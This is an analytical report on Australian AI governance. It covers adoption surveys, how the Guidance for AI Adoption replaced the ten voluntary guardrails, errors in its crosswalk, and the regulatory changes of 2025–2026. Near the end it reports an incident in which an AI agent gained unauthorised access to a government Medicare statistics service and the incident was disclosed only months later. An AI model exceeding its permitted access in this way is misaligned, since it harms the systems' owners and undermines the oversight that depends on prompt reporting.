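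Even the figure of one half may be too high. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* reproduces the question, whose answer options begin "We/We will". A firm that only intended to check its outputs could therefore choose the same answer as a firm that already did. The questionnaire does not mention the Standard, and its closest option is a commitment to "best practice guidelines", which could refer to many other guidelines.

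Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. The Australian Bureau of Statistics surveyed nearly 7,000 businesses of all sizes and found that about 12% had used AI in 2024–25. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* cites a Deloitte Access Economics survey of more than 1,000 smaller businesses in which about two thirds used it, and warns that the questions and respondents differ between such surveys. Any conversion of a share of AI users into a number of businesses therefore depends on which estimate is used.

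### What the surveys can say about cause

All of the practice figures are self-reported by organisations. Respondents to the Index were mostly the people responsible for AI, including chief technology officers and heads of data, who have reasons to describe their work favourably. They may also not know what happens in other departments. Fifth Quadrant did not verify the answers by inspecting policies, test reports or AI systems.

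The National AI Centre issued the Standard and paid for the surveys, and Fifth Quadrant sells advice on responsible AI. These interests may have influenced the questions and the commentary, though this does not mean that anyone altered the results, which are not flattering. The 2025 questionnaire included a question about what value organisations had gained from AI standards, and all seven answers in the published chart were benefits, such as higher efficiency and customer trust.

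The answers do not demonstrate that standards are effective in driving responsible practices and better business results, although Fifth Quadrant wrote that they did. Its evidence was that Leading organisations reported these benefits far more often than Emerging ones. Fifth Quadrant defines Leading organisations as those with many of the practices, and they also tend to be bigger and to have used AI for longer. Organisations with at least four years' experience of AI scored 54 on average, against 42 for the rest. A company with more money, staff and experience could adopt more practices, make better use of AI and be more likely to take up the Standard, even if the Standard had no effect.

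The same problem would affect any rise in scores over time. Between the two surveys, companies were also responding to customers, existing laws, ISO/IEC 42001 and the spread of generative AI. A company may have set up a governance committee in early 2025 for any of these reasons. To separate these reasons, Fifth Quadrant would have needed to follow the same organisations from before September 2024 and ask those that introduced a practice why they did so.

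## How the Guidance for AI Adoption turned ten guardrails into six practices

The National AI Centre was already rewriting the guardrails when Fifth Quadrant surveyed businesses about them in April 2025. It had promised a later version for developers when it released the Standard, and it began work in late 2024. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) reports that most industry stakeholders consulted on that version wanted something simpler and more practical, particularly for smaller businesses, although technical experts and professionals with more experience of AI valued the Standard as a framework to compare their own practices with. The centre also received requests for more advice on buying AI systems and on labelling or watermarking AI-generated content.

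The centre therefore had to add material for developers while making the text easier for beginners. It published the Guidance in two versions on 21 October 2025.

### Foundations and Implementation practices

Foundations is for organisations that are starting to use AI, including small businesses and charities. It has 30 short actions, which the National AI Centre divides into 13 labelled "getting started" and 17 labelled "next steps". The Implementation practices are for governance professionals and technical experts, and contain 74 numbered items. The Standard had 116 requirements, but the centre merged many of them, so the text did not shrink as much as the number of items did. For example, the first item on accountability has six parts.

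Both versions use the same six headings:

1. Decide who is accountable. A senior leader takes charge of AI governance, and the organisation writes an AI policy.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly. The organisation works out whom its AI could affect and gives them a way to complain or challenge a decision.
3. Measure and manage risks. It screens each use of AI and gives the riskier ones more attention.
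4. Share essential information. It keeps a register of its AI systems and tells people when it uses AI.
5. Test and monitor. It tests systems before and after launch, and extends its data and cybersecurity practices to cover them.
6. Maintain human control. Someone oversees each system and can pause it, override it or shut it down.

The National AI Centre also supplies a screening tool and templates for an AI policy and the register. A small firm can fill these in, whereas under the Standard it had to design its own documents.

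The centre tells beginners that they don't need to do everything at once. Risk assessments for each use, a named person for each system and training for those people all come under "next steps", so a firm could finish the 13 starting actions without any of them. Unlike the Standard, the Guidance doesn't define complete adoption, so firms that say they "follow the Guidance" may have done very different amounts of work.

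### Update or replacement

The centre calls the Guidance the "first update" of the Standard, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that it "evolves" the Standard. Allens' *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025) says the Guidance "updates (and replaces)" the Standard.

The Guidance for AI Adoption has in effect replaced the Standard. The department now marks the Standard as no longer in use, and the centre directs organisations that used it to the Implementation practices. The old guardrails are still online, which helps firms whose policies or contracts cite them by number, but a firm starting today has no reason to work through them.

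### Where each guardrail went

An appendix to the Implementation practices contains a crosswalk with an entry for each of the Standard's 116 requirements. The table below groups those entries by guardrail. A requirement can map to more than one practice.

| Guardrail | Main practice | Requirements sent there | Other practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | 1. Decide who is accountable | 20 of 21 | 2, 6 |
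| 2. Risk management | 3. Measure and manage risks | 11 of 12 | 2, 4 |
| 3. Data and security | 5. Test and monitor | 13 of 14 | 3 |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | 5. Test and monitor | 11 of 15 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 5. Human oversight | 1. Decide who is accountable | 6 of 8 | 5 |
| 6. Informing people | 4. Share essential information | 10 of 12 | 3 |
| 7. Challenges | 2. Understand impacts | 4 of 5 | 1, 4 |
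| 8. Supply chain | 4. Share essential information | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| 9. Records | 4. Share essential information | 5 of 8 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| 10. Stakeholders and fairness | 2. Understand impacts | 11 of 16 | 3, 4, 5 |

The table corrects one crosswalk entry, which matches the requirement on risk tolerance to an item about training. Surprisingly, the crosswalk maps nothing from guardrail 5 to practice 6, although both concern human control. It maps only two of the 116 requirements to practice 6, so most of that practice is either new or missing from the crosswalk.

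Eight other entries lead only to items that don't exist, such as 3.5.2 and 4.5.4. Two more refer to a part of the introduction on "documentation and record keeping" that doesn't exist either. Most of the errors look like leftovers from an earlier draft, because the crosswalk uses 2.3, 3.5, 4.5 and 4.6 for subjects that ended up in 2.2, 3.4, 4.3 and 4.4. The errors were already in the National AI Centre's first release, and the PDF on ai.gov.au still had them in July 2026.

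By August 2026 the National AI Centre had corrected some item numbers in the web version and added links to government advice on cybersecurity and privacy. The web version does not map the ten guardrails to the six practices. The centre does not appear to have issued a new edition by December 2026.

### Were all the practices integrated?

The centre claims that the Implementation practices incorporate every practice in the Standard. This is roughly true of the subjects covered, since nearly every requirement has a recognisable successor once the wrong numbers are corrected. But the Implementation practices omit some of the Standard's detail, most of all on testing.

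Requirement 4.2.1 of the Standard, on acceptance criteria, runs to 113 words and calls for measurable criteria with justified thresholds, recorded in a registry. Its successor, item 5.1.2 of the Guidance, has 27 words and requires criteria that are "clear" and reflect the system's use, context and risks. It does not mention measurement, thresholds or justifications. The Guidance's AI register includes acceptance criteria and test results, but it doesn't have to include the reasons for choosing the criteria. An outsider who wanted to dispute a threshold would have less information to use.

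The centre also removed the rule that a system must meet all its acceptance criteria before launch. Under item 5.1.5 of the Guidance, the accountable person authorises deployment "based on test results" and documents the rationale. ManufaxCo could therefore have launched its hazard detector despite the failed pilot, provided that the accountable person wrote down why. This item is close to the NIST provision that the department had deliberately made stricter in 2024.

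Several smaller requirements also disappeared or became weaker:

- Organisations no longer have to test with data kept out of training.
- Red teaming is now an example of what developers of general-purpose models might do. The Standard also expected it of a business that deployed a chatbot.
- The rule that a system's development team should not lead its audits is gone.
- Organisations don't have to document how they applied the Essential Eight cybersecurity model to each system.
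- Goals for diversity, inclusion and fairness have become a documented "commitment".

The new guidance dropped the title of guardrail 1, and with it the word "publish". Under practice 1, organisations "document and communicate" who is accountable, which they could do in an internal email. The change made little practical difference, because "publish" had appeared only in the title.

The centre dropped the separate advice for buyers that had accompanied most of the guardrails, even though it had received requests for more procurement advice. Under the new guidance, buyers should still agree on who is responsible for what, request technical details and test results, and put "the required information" in contracts. Foundations reduces the advice on testing to "Ask for proof". It doesn't advise a buyer, such as a shop with a monthly chatbot subscription, on what to do if the vendor refuses. The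 centre did better on the other request, for advice on AI-generated content, by linking to separate guidance.

A shorter text could still do more good than a stricter one if many more businesses follow it, but the centre has not published evidence that they do.

### What the centre added

Eleven of the 74 items are specifically for developers. Developers should explain their obligations to the businesses that build on their models, give deployers a way to report harm, and share test results, known risks and information about training data. The centre removed the imbalance in guardrail 8 by relaxing the demand on deployers, who, like developers, are now asked to share "as much as possible".

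Triage is new as a separate step. An organisation first identifies systems that may pose an enhanced or unacceptable risk, and enhanced-risk uses get an independent review of their testing, which can be done internally. This should save work for a company with twenty AI tools, although the Implementation practices still call for a risk assessment of every system. That assessment now considers the consequences of not deploying a system, whereas the Standard had warned organisations not to let potential benefits obscure the risks. Considering both is reasonable, since refusing a good diagnostic tool can also hurt patients, but it gives managers who already want to deploy a system another argument for doing so.

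Under item 3.4.1, organisations should report serious incidents to "relevant regulators and/or the public in a reasonable timeframe". Reporting near misses is only good practice. The Standard had covered data breaches and reports from deployers to their suppliers, but had no general provision for telling the public. The new item doesn't define a serious incident or set a deadline, so two companies could treat the same failure differently.

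Under the section on decommissioning, an organisation decides in advance what would justify switching a system off and who would do it, then plans how to tell customers, what data to keep and how to continue critical work without the system.

The most striking addition is that developers of general-purpose models should run safety evaluations that "scale with model capabilities". The centre's examples include tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, whether it gives away information useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether users can get around its safeguards. The centre doesn't specify a test, a pass mark or a level of capability at which testing becomes necessary. Few Australian businesses train such models, so this item matters mainly to a few large foreign developers, who are not obliged to follow it.

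### Alignment with other standards

The centre says the Guidance, like the Standard, aligns with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, and now also with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework on the risks of generative AI. It also took several definitions, including those of risk analysis and systemic risk, from the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, which the Standard had not cited.

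These claims are harder to check than the old ones. The centre dropped the endnotes. It refers readers to "the Crosswalk" to see how the Guidance aligns with international standards, but the only crosswalk in the document matches the Guidance with the Standard. To trace an item to an ISO clause, a reader has to use the crosswalk to find the old requirement and then look up its endnote, and both the crosswalk and the endnotes contain errors. The practices don't show which parts of the Generative AI Profile the centre used.

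### The end of the mandatory guardrails proposal

Six weeks after the Guidance came out, the Australian Government released its *National AI Plan* (2025). IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* quotes the plan's central commitment, that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". These laws include privacy, consumer and workplace law. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* concluded that the government would neither introduce a standalone AI Act nor make the proposed guardrails mandatory. Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a national AI plan* went further, saying the government had "officially abandoned" the guardrails.

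The Guidance retains a trace of the old policy by recommending that organisations keep their AI registers detailed enough to support "future conformance assessments", which the mandatory guardrails would have introduced.

### New laws in 2026

The government changed course again in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced mandatory standards for large data centres and AI training, which they expected to legislate early in 2027. Data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply and use water efficiently. The office coordinating this work opened on 15 July, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes this as a shift away from the plan's preference for voluntary guidance.

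For most businesses, the Guidance remained voluntary after the announcement. Sibenco's *AI ethics* points out that the standards do not cover all developers, deployers or high-risk uses. A bank that scores loan applicants, for example, still has no AI-specific legal obligation to follow the six practices. Neely reports that the first proposals, in a September consultation paper, covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier models.

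Frontier developers' position changed much more. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government service that reports Medicare statistics, and OpenAI told the government months later. White describes the response announced on 10 November in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Frontier developers would have to strengthen their security, submit models to outside evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and report incidents promptly. A new regulator could impose "significant" penalties. The Guidance already covers similar topics, but it allows independent reviewers to be internal and sets no deadline for incident reports.

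Deployers face a more immediate change. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Neely notes that human review of the output does not exempt a decision. The Guidance mentions this date in its list of relevant laws. A firm with a good AI register could find the affected decisions quickly, but it would still have to rewrite its privacy policy.

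### Adopting early to prepare for law

The department's 2024 prediction that early adopters would have less to change later has turned out poorly. A firm that followed the Standard to get ready for mandatory guardrails was preparing for rules that the government dropped 15 months later, and the laws the government proposed in 2026 are mostly aimed at other companies.

The strength of the argument depends on how likely a law is and how much of the early work would count towards it. Suppose early adoption costs a firm $100,000 and would save it $150,000 if a matching law arrived. On this ground alone, adoption pays only if the chance of that law is above two thirds. After December 2025, few deployers could reasonably have thought a law that likely.

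Registers, test records and complaints procedures are useful under almost any law. They help a firm comply with the new privacy rule, answer a regulator or defend a negligence claim. These are good reasons to follow the Guidance, but they rest mainly on existing laws. The centre itself seems to have dropped the prediction. It now gives four reasons to adopt the Guidance (trust, the benefits of AI, confidence to use more of it, and help with a complex governance landscape), and none is preparation for a future Australian law.

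### The dispute over voluntary guidance

Ayres and Charlton, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, defended a carefully calibrated approach that would let Australia gain investment and productivity from AI. The best argument for this policy is that binding law already applies to firms using AI, as Trivago found, and voluntary guidance can fill in the practical detail. The centre revised that guidance within 13 months, which would be quick for legislation. Mallesons' *Australia's AI Plan* notes that avoiding the mandatory guardrails also reduces the compliance burden on companies. Small firms would probably have felt that burden most.

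Greens senator David Shoebridge called for "real protections, not glib assurances" about existing laws, as Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails* reports. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, described that plan as little more than "a single dot point". They also cite the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who warned that without guardrails young people could be "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". Legal and academic experts quoted in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* were most worried about high-stakes automated decisions.

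This criticism is well founded. Existing law mostly applies after the harm has occurred, and a rejected job applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has little chance of bringing a claim. Disclosure and complaints procedures would help her, but they are voluntary for most private employers, and most organisations in the 2025 Index had no recourse process for the public. The companies least inclined to treat her fairly are also the least likely to adopt these procedures. The new privacy rule closes part of this gap for employers that the Privacy Act covers.

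The defenders are more persuasive about ordinary, low-risk uses. If a law made a café document acceptance criteria for its booking chatbot, the burden would outweigh the benefit. But the department had proposed mandatory guardrails only for high-risk settings and general-purpose models, so that burden is a weak argument against the proposal, unless the law treated every business that used a general-purpose chatbot as a regulated deployer.

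The Medicare incident is evidence against relying on voluntary reporting by frontier developers. Since October 2025, the Guidance had called for serious incidents to be reported within a reasonable time, but the government still did not learn of an intrusion into its own systems for months. It is unclear whether OpenAI had agreed to follow the Guidance, but the Guidance did not oblige it to.
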